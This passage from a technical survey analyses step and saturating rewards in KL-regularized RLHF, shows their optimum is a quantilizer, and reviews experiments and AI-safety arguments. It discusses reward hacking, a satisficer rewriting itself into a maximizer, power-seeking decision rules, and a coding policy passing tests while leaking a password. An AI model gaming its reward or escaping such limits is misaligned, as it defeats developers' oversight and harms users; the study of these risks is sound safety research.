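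With the cap, all four rewards equal the raw scores, so training goes back to maximizing the score. If these were the only possible responses and equally probable under the reference policy, the optimum at β = 0.1 would give the best one 99.3% of the probability. This helps if maximizing the score brings the policy up to the threshold, where the maximizing stops. On a prompt where no response reaches τ, the policy keeps maximizing the score and can end up exploiting errors in it. The sigmoid has a milder effect, with 57% on the best response. With a step plus a bonus, only the bonus varies, so training teaches only length or format.

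GRPO's division by the standard deviation also weakens the case for rewards that level off without becoming exactly flat. Rewards of 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996 normalize to the same values as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, though exactly equal rewards still normalize to zero. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by that standard deviation, so a nearly flat reward has a much smaller effective β.

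A step reward also gives no signal when every sampled response is acceptable. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports small gains from ordinary GRPO on such training problems. The average benchmark score rose from 28.15 to 28.93 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 35.76 to 38.74 for one with 4 billion. Adding a reward model raised the scores to 29.62 and 40.24. The missing signal is a fault for a developer who wants better benchmark scores, but one who wants the truncated reference distribution has no reason to change a policy that already gives only acceptable responses.

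Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make a related objection to thresholds. Once a response crosses the threshold, the objective gives no incentive to improve it, so the resulting policy can do well at that threshold and poorly at higher ones. Their alternative maximizes the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. This suits tasks such as speeding up code, where further improvement is always valuable. They deliberately give up flatness, so their method offers no protection where the ranking of good responses is mostly noise.

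### Typicality bias

Random errors in a score favour arbitrary responses, while a systematic bias can favour common ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human annotators prefer familiar text. They draw on psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things one has met before. They model the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

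with α above zero, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Putting this into the exponential tilt multiplies each response's weight by exp(α log π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). The optimum is therefore

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

If the true reward is flat over the acceptable responses, their probabilities are proportional to π_ref^(1+α/β). The exponent is greater than one, so common responses gain probability and rare ones lose it, as in sampling at a lower temperature. In the five-response example, the truncated reference distribution gives the acceptable responses probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. With α = β, these become 0.11, 0.53 and 0.36. With α = 10β, the second response has probability 0.90.

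Under this model, when the true reward is not exactly flat, a rarer response becomes more likely than a more common one if its true reward is higher by more than (α + β) times the log-ratio of their reference probabilities. Reducing β lowers this threshold, but never below α times the log-ratio.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the response to which a base model assigned higher probability was also rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

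These numbers are good evidence of a positive association, but they do not give the exponent directly. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to α = 0.0057, which gives an exponent of 1.11 at β = 0.05 and 6.7 at β = 0.001. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clearer response may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the estimate may reflect a real difference in quality. Finally, the probabilities came from base models, whereas the reference policy in RLHF has usually had further training.

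*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that more preference data would not remove the bias, since even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it. The paper also found that mode collapse is not inevitable, and that outputs can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

Thresholding the biased score removes the extra exponent, but the bias survives in the choice of which responses to accept. A response passes if

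r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) ≥ τ,

so a response ten times rarer than another needs a true reward that is higher by 2.3α to get the same score. If all the responses have the same true reward c, the test accepts exactly those with a reference probability of at least exp((τ − c)/α).

Suppose the three acceptable responses in the example are equally good, α is 0.5 and τ is one point below their true reward. The bias lowers their scores by 1.15, 0.76 and 0.86. The first response falls below τ and gets no probability, while the other two split it 55% to 45%. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 left the first response with 11%. A lower threshold would readmit it, along with any common responses that are slightly worse.

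### Where to put the threshold

A fixed threshold works well for a verifier with a known range. Bradley–Terry scores are harder to threshold because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the model's predictions, so a score of 3 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward that levelled off around the same score on every prompt did worse than the raw score.

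Another option is a percentile of the current batch. GX-Chen and colleagues use an upper percentile of the sampled rewards on tasks without a verifier, as part of a method that also changes the rewards above the threshold. This guarantees that some responses pass, but the threshold rises as the policy improves. Suppose that a developer combines it with a plain step reward and accepts the top quarter of each prompt's current samples. If training settles down, the policy gives acceptable responses a quarter of the time and is also optimal for the final threshold. The odds formula then requires

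1/3 = (A / (1 − A)) · exp(Δ/β).

With Δ = 1, the reference policy would reach the final threshold about once in 450 attempts at β = 0.2, and about once in 1.5 billion at β = 0.05. Setting the threshold at a batch percentile therefore restores most of the pressure to maximize that the threshold was meant to remove.

A response's percentile under the reference policy stays fixed during training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher, estimated from responses sampled before training. A threshold of 0.85 on this scale would set the acceptance rate A to 0.15 for every prompt, so a given β would produce the same leakage on each. As β approaches zero, the optimum would become a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of a base distribution.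 The paper instead uses the percentile as a graded reward, which is far from flat. If scores vary continuously, the optimum then puts about 63% of its probability on the top fraction β of reference responses, which is the top thousandth when β = 0.001.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also used the 85th percentile for helpfulness, estimated from 64 responses per prompt. The share of responses above a percentile estimated directly from that many samples has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the actual acceptance rate could easily be 10% or 20% rather than the intended 15%. They smoothed the estimates by training models to predict the mean and spread of each prompt's scores.

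A percentile measures how a response ranks against the reference policy's other responses, not how good it is. A threshold at the 85th percentile rejects many good responses on an easy prompt, and it accepts the highest-scoring 15% of wrong answers on a prompt where the reference policy is always wrong.

### Wrongly accepted responses

With a step reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every accepted response by the same factor, including those accepted by mistake. The share of accepted responses that are good is therefore the same at the optimum as under the reference policy, at every β.

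Consider a scorer that accepts 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. If the reference policy gives good responses half the time, 95% of accepted responses are good, but if it gives them 1% of the time, only 15% are. In the second case, lowering β leads to a policy whose responses are almost always accepted but are bad 85% of the time. A stricter threshold helps only if it rejects proportionally more bad responses than good ones.

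When the reward is a raw score and β is small, a single bad response with an extreme score can take nearly all the probability, however rare it was under the reference model. A step reward gives that response no more reward than any other accepted response.

### Experiments with saturating and binary rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues aim for the reference policy conditioned on the response being good, which is close to the truncated reference distribution. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response with score s_ref. The matching reward is the log-probability that the response is good, log σ(s(y) − s_ref), where σ is the sigmoid. This reward is almost linear in s(y) below s_ref and levels off above it.

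Their example has two responses that would beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. The transformed reward has a larger effect at smaller values of β, multiplying the ratio by 1.2 at β = 0.05 and by about 8,500 at β = 0.001.

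The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and for harmlessness. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw score, according to two separate evaluators. It also reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or advising the user to consult a professional. This might make responses more varied, but the study did not measure the diversity of responses to a given prompt.

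In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the sigmoid itself, centred on the scores of reference responses, and called the method Preference As Reward. They trained Gemma2-2B with β = 0.005 and compared the trained model with the supervised model it started from. The table gives win rates adjusted for response length.

| Reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
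|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of a running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% |

In a separate test, capping the reward at lower fixed values, as in min(s, 5), also reduced reward hacking. Clipping to a moving range may have failed because the range could rise with the policy's scores. Preference As Reward had a smaller advantage under GRPO, where Qwen3-4B-Base ended with a slightly higher win rate when trained on the raw score (about 0.84 against 0.81).

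The sigmoid's success here cannot come from flatness at the exact optimum. Fu and colleagues found that scores on the 0-to-1 scale tracked judged quality less well above about 0.8. The remaining range of 0.2 is 40 times their β, enough to change a ratio by a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷. They attribute the benefit mainly to more stable training, especially of the critic, a second network that predicts future reward. They did not measure diversity either.

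A binary reward avoids this problem. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tests one against graded alternatives, training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and β = 0.001. For the binary reward, a verifier model compares the whole response with retrieved documents and returns 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. The graded baseline, VeriScore, rewards the share of claims that the documents support.

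| Measure | Before training | Graded VeriScore | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Binarizing a reward is not enough on its own if the underlying score accepts the wrong responses. When VeriScore was turned into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5, the model remained sensitive to style and lost general quality.

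An honest "I don't know" also earns a reward of 1, so truncating the reference distribution should produce selective abstention. Suppose that on an obscure question the original model abstains 2% of the time and is right 0.1% of the time. With the wrong answers removed, the truncated model abstains 95% of the time. On a familiar question, where the original model is right 80% of the time and abstains 1% of the time, the truncated model almost always answers. The trained model moved in this direction. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. It was still far from the limit, where it would give no wrong answers.

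The limit also favours short responses, because every additional claim could be wrong. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a ten-claim answer passes 60% of the time and a thirty-claim answer 21%. In the trained model's biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. In a separate comparison of KL coefficients, β = 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers and β = 0.003 prevented them. With a reward gap of 1, the exact optima at these two settings are practically identical, so the difference must come from how far training had moved the model. Chen and colleagues measured the number of claims and the quality of answers, but not how varied the answers were.

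*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured diversity in models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Training with instruction-following rewards preserved 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and training with code rewards preserved 88%. The tasks differed along with the rewards, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward's flatness.

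GX-Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by asking a language model with 3 billion parameters to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s. They trained with several values of β and several random seeds, and all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended with the model giving a single answer. In most of these runs the answer was 1, which the reference model already produced more often. The runs that ended with only 2s cannot reflect the optimum, which would have kept 1 more common.

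## Satisficing, quantilizers and the cap on amplification

Under a thresholded reward, a response that is good enough earns as much as the best one. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", for setting a standard and accepting an option that meets it, without comparing all the alternatives. His 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, describes how people decide in these terms.

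AI safety researchers became interested in satisficing because a system that stops at "good enough" seems less likely to exploit errors in its goal than one that maximizes its score. The truncated reference distribution is a special case of quantilization, one of their proposals, so quantilization's guarantees and weaknesses apply to it too.

### Which acceptable option?

When several options meet the standard, the standard alone does not determine the choice. Someone looking for a flat below a certain rent may view flats one at a time and take the first that qualifies, so the result depends on the viewing order. An artificial satisficer also needs a rule for choosing among the options that qualify.

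With the KL penalty, the optimal policy chooses among acceptable responses in proportion to their reference probabilities, because the log-ratio formula implies that responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy. As β approaches zero, this becomes equivalent to sampling responses from the reference policy one at a time and taking the first acceptable one, as the flat-hunter does with flats.

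*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the same formula to show how errors in a proxy reward lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. A step reward gives any two acceptable responses the same reward, so there is no difference in reward between them to magnify.

Other tie-breaking rules can be riskier. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that many decision rules, including some that do not maximize, tend to seek power under most of the goals a designer could give them. Roughly, some options keep more outcomes reachable than others, so a rule that gives every acceptable outcome the same weight will often choose those options. With a KL penalty, an outcome's weight depends on how often the reference policy brings it about. This reduces the risk only if the reference policy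 rarely seeks power.

### Could a satisficer build a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong objected to satisficing in "Satisficers want to become maximisers", a 2011 post on the *Satisficer* page of the discussion forum LessWrong. His satisficer is an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. If the target is nine paperclips, for instance, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having built ten. But it could also reach the target by becoming a maximizer, whose expected utility would be at least as high. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be the easiest route, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

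A commenter on the post described a case where the agent would have to do so. A game show starts with a coin toss. If the agent loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 paperclips or decline them and receive 10. An agent with a target of 9 would accept the 9 if it won, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. As a maximizer, it would choose the 10 instead, so before the toss it would expect 9, which meets the target.

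The KL penalty weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. Under a step reward, a response that hands the task to a maximizer earns as much as any other acceptable response, and the penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy delegates to a maximizer once in a million responses and gives acceptable responses half the time, the optimal policy delegates at most twice in a million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* announcement gives essentially this reply for quantilizers. Building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to imitate a distribution in which building maximizers is rare, even if it is a good way to satisfice.

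The reply fails when nearly every acceptable response involves delegation, which is most likely on tasks too hard for the model to do itself. The penalty also applies only to the model's own responses. If a response creates another system, the cap limits how often the model gives that response but not what the new system does. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize.

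Aspiration-based agents choose differently among acceptable policies. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent whose user specifies acceptable ranges for the expected totals of several criteria. The agent picks actions that keep totals in those ranges achievable, and it updates its aspirations as it acts. Many policies usually qualify, so the designer can also make the agent prefer actions that look safe by some rule of thumb. This requires explicit safety criteria, while a KL penalty relies on whatever caution the reference policy already has.

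### What a quantilizer is

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A q-quantilizer ranks the options by a score and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, in proportion to base probability. With q = 0.1, it picks a random option from the best 10%. With q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the options that the base distribution includes.

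Here the base distribution is π_ref. The top fraction may end in the middle of a group of responses with the same score, so the exact definition has to say how to divide that group. Let t be the lowest score for which P_ref(s > t) ≤ q, where P_ref is probability under the reference policy. The quantilizer gives response y the probability

Q(y) = π_ref(y)/q if s(y) > t,

Q(y) = [1 − P_ref(s > t)/q] · π_ref(y)/P_ref(s = t) if s(y) = t,

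Q(y) = 0 if s(y) < t.

Each response scoring above the boundary score t gets 1/q times its reference probability, and responses scoring exactly t share the remaining probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

In the five-response example, suppose the three acceptable responses, with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the other two score 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 gives the first response probability 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. The second lies on the boundary and gets the remaining 0.60. With q = 0.5, the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which is the truncated reference distribution.

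This holds whenever the threshold τ selects exactly the top fraction q. By definition, P_ref(s ≥ τ) = A. Set q = A and let t be the highest score below τ. Then P_ref(s > t) = A, and any lower cutoff would include more than A, so t is the boundary score. Responses scoring t get total probability 1 − A/A = 0, and every acceptable response y gets π_ref(y)/A. If scores vary continuously, the boundary is τ itself, and responses at the boundary have total probability zero. The truncated reference distribution is therefore the quantilizer with q = A.

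If the quantilizer ranks responses only as acceptable or unacceptable, the same is true of the optimum at every positive β. Each acceptable response has the multiplier exp(Δ/β)/Z, and setting this equal to 1/q gives

q = A + (1 − A) exp(−Δ/β).

The unacceptable responses share the remaining probability in proportion to π_ref, as the tie rule requires. As β falls from infinity to zero, q falls from 1 to A. The optimum of KL-regularized training with a step reward is therefore a quantilizer.

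With a binary score, the resulting distribution depends on the tie rule. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in allowing any ordering of tied options, so only one of them receives a partial share. In the binary-score example with q = 0.25, this rule could again give 0.40 to the first response, 0.60 to the second and nothing to the third. The proportional rule instead gives the truncated reference distribution for every q up to A.

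### One threshold, many values of q

With a fixed threshold, q varies between prompts. If the reference policy answers a prompt acceptably half the time, the trained policy in the limit is a 0.5-quantilizer on that prompt, which at most doubles the probability of any response. If the reference policy answers acceptably only one time in a thousand, the limit is a 0.001-quantilizer, which can make a response 1,000 times as likely. The protection is therefore weakest on the hardest prompts, where developers also tend to know least about what an acceptable-looking response might contain.

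A fixed q would give every prompt the same protection, but it would have the drawbacks of a percentile threshold. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer would give acceptable responses only 1% of the time when A is 0.001, and it would sample only from the top fifth of the acceptable responses when A is 0.5.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also defines a quantilizing agent by a reward threshold rather than a fraction. It leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust the threshold itself as it learns about its environment.

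A developer can compromise by choosing the KL coefficient β, because no multiplier can exceed exp(Δ/β). Setting β = Δ/log 100, or 0.217 when Δ = 1, ensures that no response becomes more than 100 times as likely on any prompt at the exact optimum. The optimal policy then gives an acceptable response 99% of the time when A is 0.5, 92% when A is 0.1 and 9% when A is 0.001. The cap therefore leaves a high failure rate on the hardest prompts.

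### The cap and hidden costs

The cap follows from the formula for the multiplier. Under a step reward, Z = (1 − A) + A exp(Δ/β). This is at least A exp(Δ/β), and it is also at least 1. So for every response,

π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(Δ/β)/Z ≤ min(1/A, exp(Δ/β)).

Now suppose that responses carry a hidden cost c(y), which the reward ignores and which is never negative. If M is the largest multiplier, the expected cost under the optimal policy is

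E_π\*[c] = Σ π\*(y) c(y) ≤ M Σ π_ref(y) c(y) = M · E_ref[c].

Training can therefore multiply the expected hidden cost by no more than the cap, even if we don't know which responses are harmful. The table compares the exact multiplier with the cap for Δ = 1.

| A | β | Multiplier of acceptable responses | Cap | Acceptable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.4 | 10 | 94% |
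| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.996 | 10 | 99.96% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 129 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 957 | 1,000 | 96% |

A coding assistant's reference policy might, once in a million responses, write a program that passes all the tests but leaks a password. Under the optimal policy, the leak rate is at most 10 in a million if A is 0.1, but it can reach one in a thousand if A is 0.001.

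On the harder prompt, β = 0.2 would reduce the leaks to 129 in a million, but it would reduce the number of working programs by the same factor. At any β, one passing program in a thousand leaks the password.

The bound describes the worst case, where all the hidden cost falls on acceptable responses. The expected cost doesn't rise if costly responses are equally common among acceptable and unacceptable ones, and it falls if the acceptability check rejects costly responses more often than others.

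The bound is also relative to the current reference policy, which may already be the result of earlier training. Suppose an earlier round kept a tenth of the original model's responses to a prompt, and a new round keeps a tenth of those. A response can then be 100 times as likely as it was under the original model. If developers replace the reference policy after each round, the cap relative to the original model is the product of the caps from each round.

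### Graded and unbounded rewards

A related cap holds for any reward. For a given response y, the sum Z includes every response that scores at least as high, so Z is at least P_ref(r ≥ r(y)) · exp(r(y)/β). It follows that

π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ 1 / P_ref(r ≥ r(y)).

Training can multiply a response's probability by at most 1/p, where p is the probability that the reference policy produces a response with at least as high a reward. Under a step reward, all acceptable responses share the highest reward, so their cap is 1/A. Under a graded reward, the best response may have a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, which makes its cap a billion. In the five-response example at β = 0.02, the graded reward makes the first response 9.85 times as likely as under the reference policy, close to its cap of 10, while the step reward doubles its probability.

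If a graded reward ranges from 0 to R, no multiplier can exceed exp(R/β). At β = 0.2 and R = 1, this cap is 148, the same as for a step reward. At β = 0.001, it is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to offer practical protection.

If rewards are unbounded, there may be no optimum. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of at least R with probability 1/R². Responses with rewards of a million or more then have probability 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. A policy that chooses such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise follows the reference policy, has an average reward of at least 10,000 and a KL divergence of about 0.22. It can raise the average without limit, while keeping the divergence small, by choosing responses with even rarer and higher rewards. If these enormous rewards are scoring errors, the policy can have a small KL divergence and still be wrong in a way that matters.

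*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers a more general explanation of why policies with high proxy reward and low real reward can appear at moderate KL divergences. It studies a reference policy trained to imitate a trusted one. A learned imitator must assign some probability to behaviour it has never seen, which a capable agent may exploit. The paper calls quantilization a close relative of KL regularization. However, a KL limit constrains only the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference's, which can be small even if a few rare responses become billions of times as likely, while a quantilizer limits the ratio for every response. With a step reward, the KL-regularized optimum bounds both the average log-ratio and each individual ratio.

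### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also apply a score without training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and a scorer selects the highest-scoring one. A response can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely and multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most n.

Comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory LessWrong post, describe how to build a quantilizer from a language model by estimating the score at the chosen percentile from samples, then drawing responses until one exceeds that score. They suggest best-of-n as a simpler, less exact substitute that is almost as good.

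With a binary score, best-of-n is a quantilizer. If any of the n samples are acceptable, it picks one of them at random, which gives a draw from the truncated reference distribution. Otherwise, it returns a draw from the reference distribution restricted to unacceptable responses. This happens with probability (1 − A)ⁿ, which is the leakage. The relative probabilities within each group are those of the reference policy, so best-of-n produces the same policy as the KL-regularized optimum at some value of β. To match β = 0.2 with Δ = 1, it needs about 27 samples when A is 0.1 and about 138 when A is 0.001.

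The methods differ when the score is graded. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, if no two responses tie, best-of-n beats a single reference response n/(n + 1) of the time and has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the reference policy. Its win rate is always within one percentage point of the highest possible at that divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this KL formula is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete. In one of its examples, the true divergence levels off at log 2 and the win rate at 0.75 as n grows. The truncated reference distribution has the same values when A is one half and a tie counts as half a win.

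The results for average reward are similar. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence, and in its experiments best-of-n comes close to that limit for every n. The paper also finds more reward hacking with smaller KL penalties. But two policies with similar average rewards can assign very different probabilities to rare responses, as the following example shows, assuming that scores under the reference policy are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

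| Rule | Average score | KL from π_ref | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 10 |
| Exponential tilt of the raw score, same KL | 1.67 | 1.40 | no limit |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.30 | 10 |

The tilt makes a response five standard deviations above the mean more than 1,000 times as likely, while best-of-10 makes it at most 10 times as likely. If extreme scores are usually scoring errors, this difference in likelihood matters more than the small difference in average score. The quantilizer has the same largest multiplier as best-of-10 but a higher average score, because it applies the full multiplier to every response in the top tenth. Best-of-10 picks a response from outside the top tenth about 35% of the time.

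### Taylor's optimality theorem

Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible non-negative cost function. Because the bound covers every such function, it holds even when the costs are unknown. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because RLHF already keeps a model near a reference policy by other means.

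The proof begins with a cost that falls entirely on one response. The condition must hold for every such cost, so π(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q for every y. Conversely, any policy that satisfies this inequality satisfies the condition for every cost. The problem is therefore to maximize the average score with the probability of each response capped at π_ref(y)/q. The solution is the q-quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring response its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

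For a step reward, a similar argument shows that the truncated reference distribution is the only policy that minimizes the largest multiplier among those that give only acceptable responses. For any such policy π, the average of the multiplier π(y)/π_ref(y), weighted by the truncated reference distribution, is exactly 1/A. At least one response must therefore have a multiplier of 1/A or more, and the maximum equals 1/A only if all acceptable responses have the same multiplier, as they do under the truncated reference distribution. This distribution also has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy among fully acceptable policies.

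The bound also indicates when truncation is worth the risk. Let an acceptable response be worth 1 and an unacceptable one 0, and let k be the expected hidden cost of the reference policy in the same units. For q between A and 1, a quantilizer with a binary score gives acceptable responses A/q of the time at an expected hidden cost of at most k/q. The guaranteed net value is

(A − k)/q.

The guarantee is highest at q = A, which is full truncation, if k is less than A, and at q = 1, which leaves the reference policy unchanged, if k is greater than A.

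Suppose that one leak in the password example cancels the value of 10,000 working programs. With a leak rate of one in a million, k is 0.01. Truncation then raises the guaranteed value from 0.09 to 0.9 when A is 0.1, but lowers it from −0.009 to −9 when A is 0.001. These are worst cases, and an actual scorer may reject some of the leaky programs, but the example shows why an acceptable result on a very hard prompt may not be worth the risk of a leak.

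The theorem assumes that we know nothing about which responses are harmful. With more information, another rule can do better. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2023, considers proxies that become less reliable at higher scores. If the error grows fast enough there, the best rule also excludes the highest scores. A developer who suspects that extreme scores indicate exploits could add such an upper limit to a step reward. With A = 0.1, excluding the top 1% of reference responses raises the cap only from 10 to 11.1.

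### When the guarantee fails

Carey examined what the guarantee requires. The true reward is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer specifies, and a hidden reward, which the designer leaves out. The average hidden reward of the demonstrations that form the base distribution is at least −k. If the hidden reward of any action is at most c, where c is zero or more, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

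E_Q[explicit reward] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

Taylor's case, where the hidden part can only be a cost, corresponds to c = 0.

Without an upper limit on the hidden reward, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations could mask large hidden losses. Suppose half the demonstrations have a hidden reward of +100 and half have −100, so k is 0. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on the explicit reward, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only harmful actions and averages −100. MIRI's announcement also mentions that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value.

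Something similar could happen with language models. A reward that sets a length limit on medical answers might reject those that are longer because they warn about a dangerous drug interaction. The reference policy's average record would look good because of those warnings, but the truncated policy would no longer give them.

Carey proved that if hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes either from maximizing the explicit reward or from pure imitation. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. Taylor's result requires a limit only on the average hidden loss under the base distribution, so a single action's loss may be arbitrarily large. That average is hard to estimate when rare disasters dominate it. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that the hidden loss of each action must be bounded above, but Taylor's result does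 not need this.

Carey also notes that adding an imitation bonus to a reward does not necessarily help. A method that picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of reward and bonus can choose one that almost never appears in the demonstrations and has unlimited hidden losses. The KL penalty combines the imitation bonus β log π_ref(y) with an entropy term that keeps the optimum spread across responses. Without the entropy term, the optimum for the five-response example under a step reward would always give the second response, the most common acceptable one.

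### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three modified video-game and simulation environments, each with an explicit reward that a learner could exploit.

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley between two hills and should reach the finish as soon as possible. The explicit reward was its distance to the right, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward. The explicit reward was how far it leaned forward at the ankle, and the trained agent leaned over and fell. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the game's score, and the agent learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and scores points. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball this way.

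The quantilizers were trained to imitate the top fraction q of human demonstrations, ranked by the explicit reward, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. There were 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. In all three environments, the maximizing agents got a high explicit reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximizing agents.

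The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden reward could not be positive.

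Finite data may explain part of this, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four. The quantilizers also only approximated the distribution they were meant to copy. The experiments support quantilizing a flawed reward rather than maximizing it, but they give little reason to expect quantilizing to improve on the base distribution unless the explicit reward tracks the true reward well among good demonstrations, as it did in Hopper.

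### More power, more danger

Adam Jermyn argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that quantilizing adds little to the safety of a language model. To make a quantilizer more capable, a developer must lower q, which shifts its output towards responses that are rarer in the trusted distribution. A model that imitates people might then produce the work of a better biologist than any now living, or the work of a deceptive AI posing as one. The gain in capability is about log₂(1/q) bits, and naive sampling needs about 1/q draws to achieve it. For q = 0.001, that is about 10 bits for 1,000 draws.

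One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a maximizer when the model they sample from is safe and the task needs only light filtering, and were never meant to be safer than that model. This seems right, and it limits how much safety a threshold can provide. When A is 0.5, the truncated reference distribution stays close to a model that has presumably had some testing, but when A is one in a million, its responses are ones that tests of the reference policy would almost never have sampled.

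*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar formal result. Unless the designer specifies the proxy reward with an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it causes a catastrophe. With any number of bits, however, there is a proxy for which a sufficiently constrained agent does better than the status quo. Some optimization is therefore beneficial, but the designer cannot use the theorem to determine in advance where to stop. *Embedded Agency* describes the practical danger that measured performance may keep improving as the designer turns up the optimization, until the system fails.

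For a step reward, the threshold τ plays this role. Lowering β cannot raise any multiplier above 1/A, but raising τ lowers A and so raises this cap.

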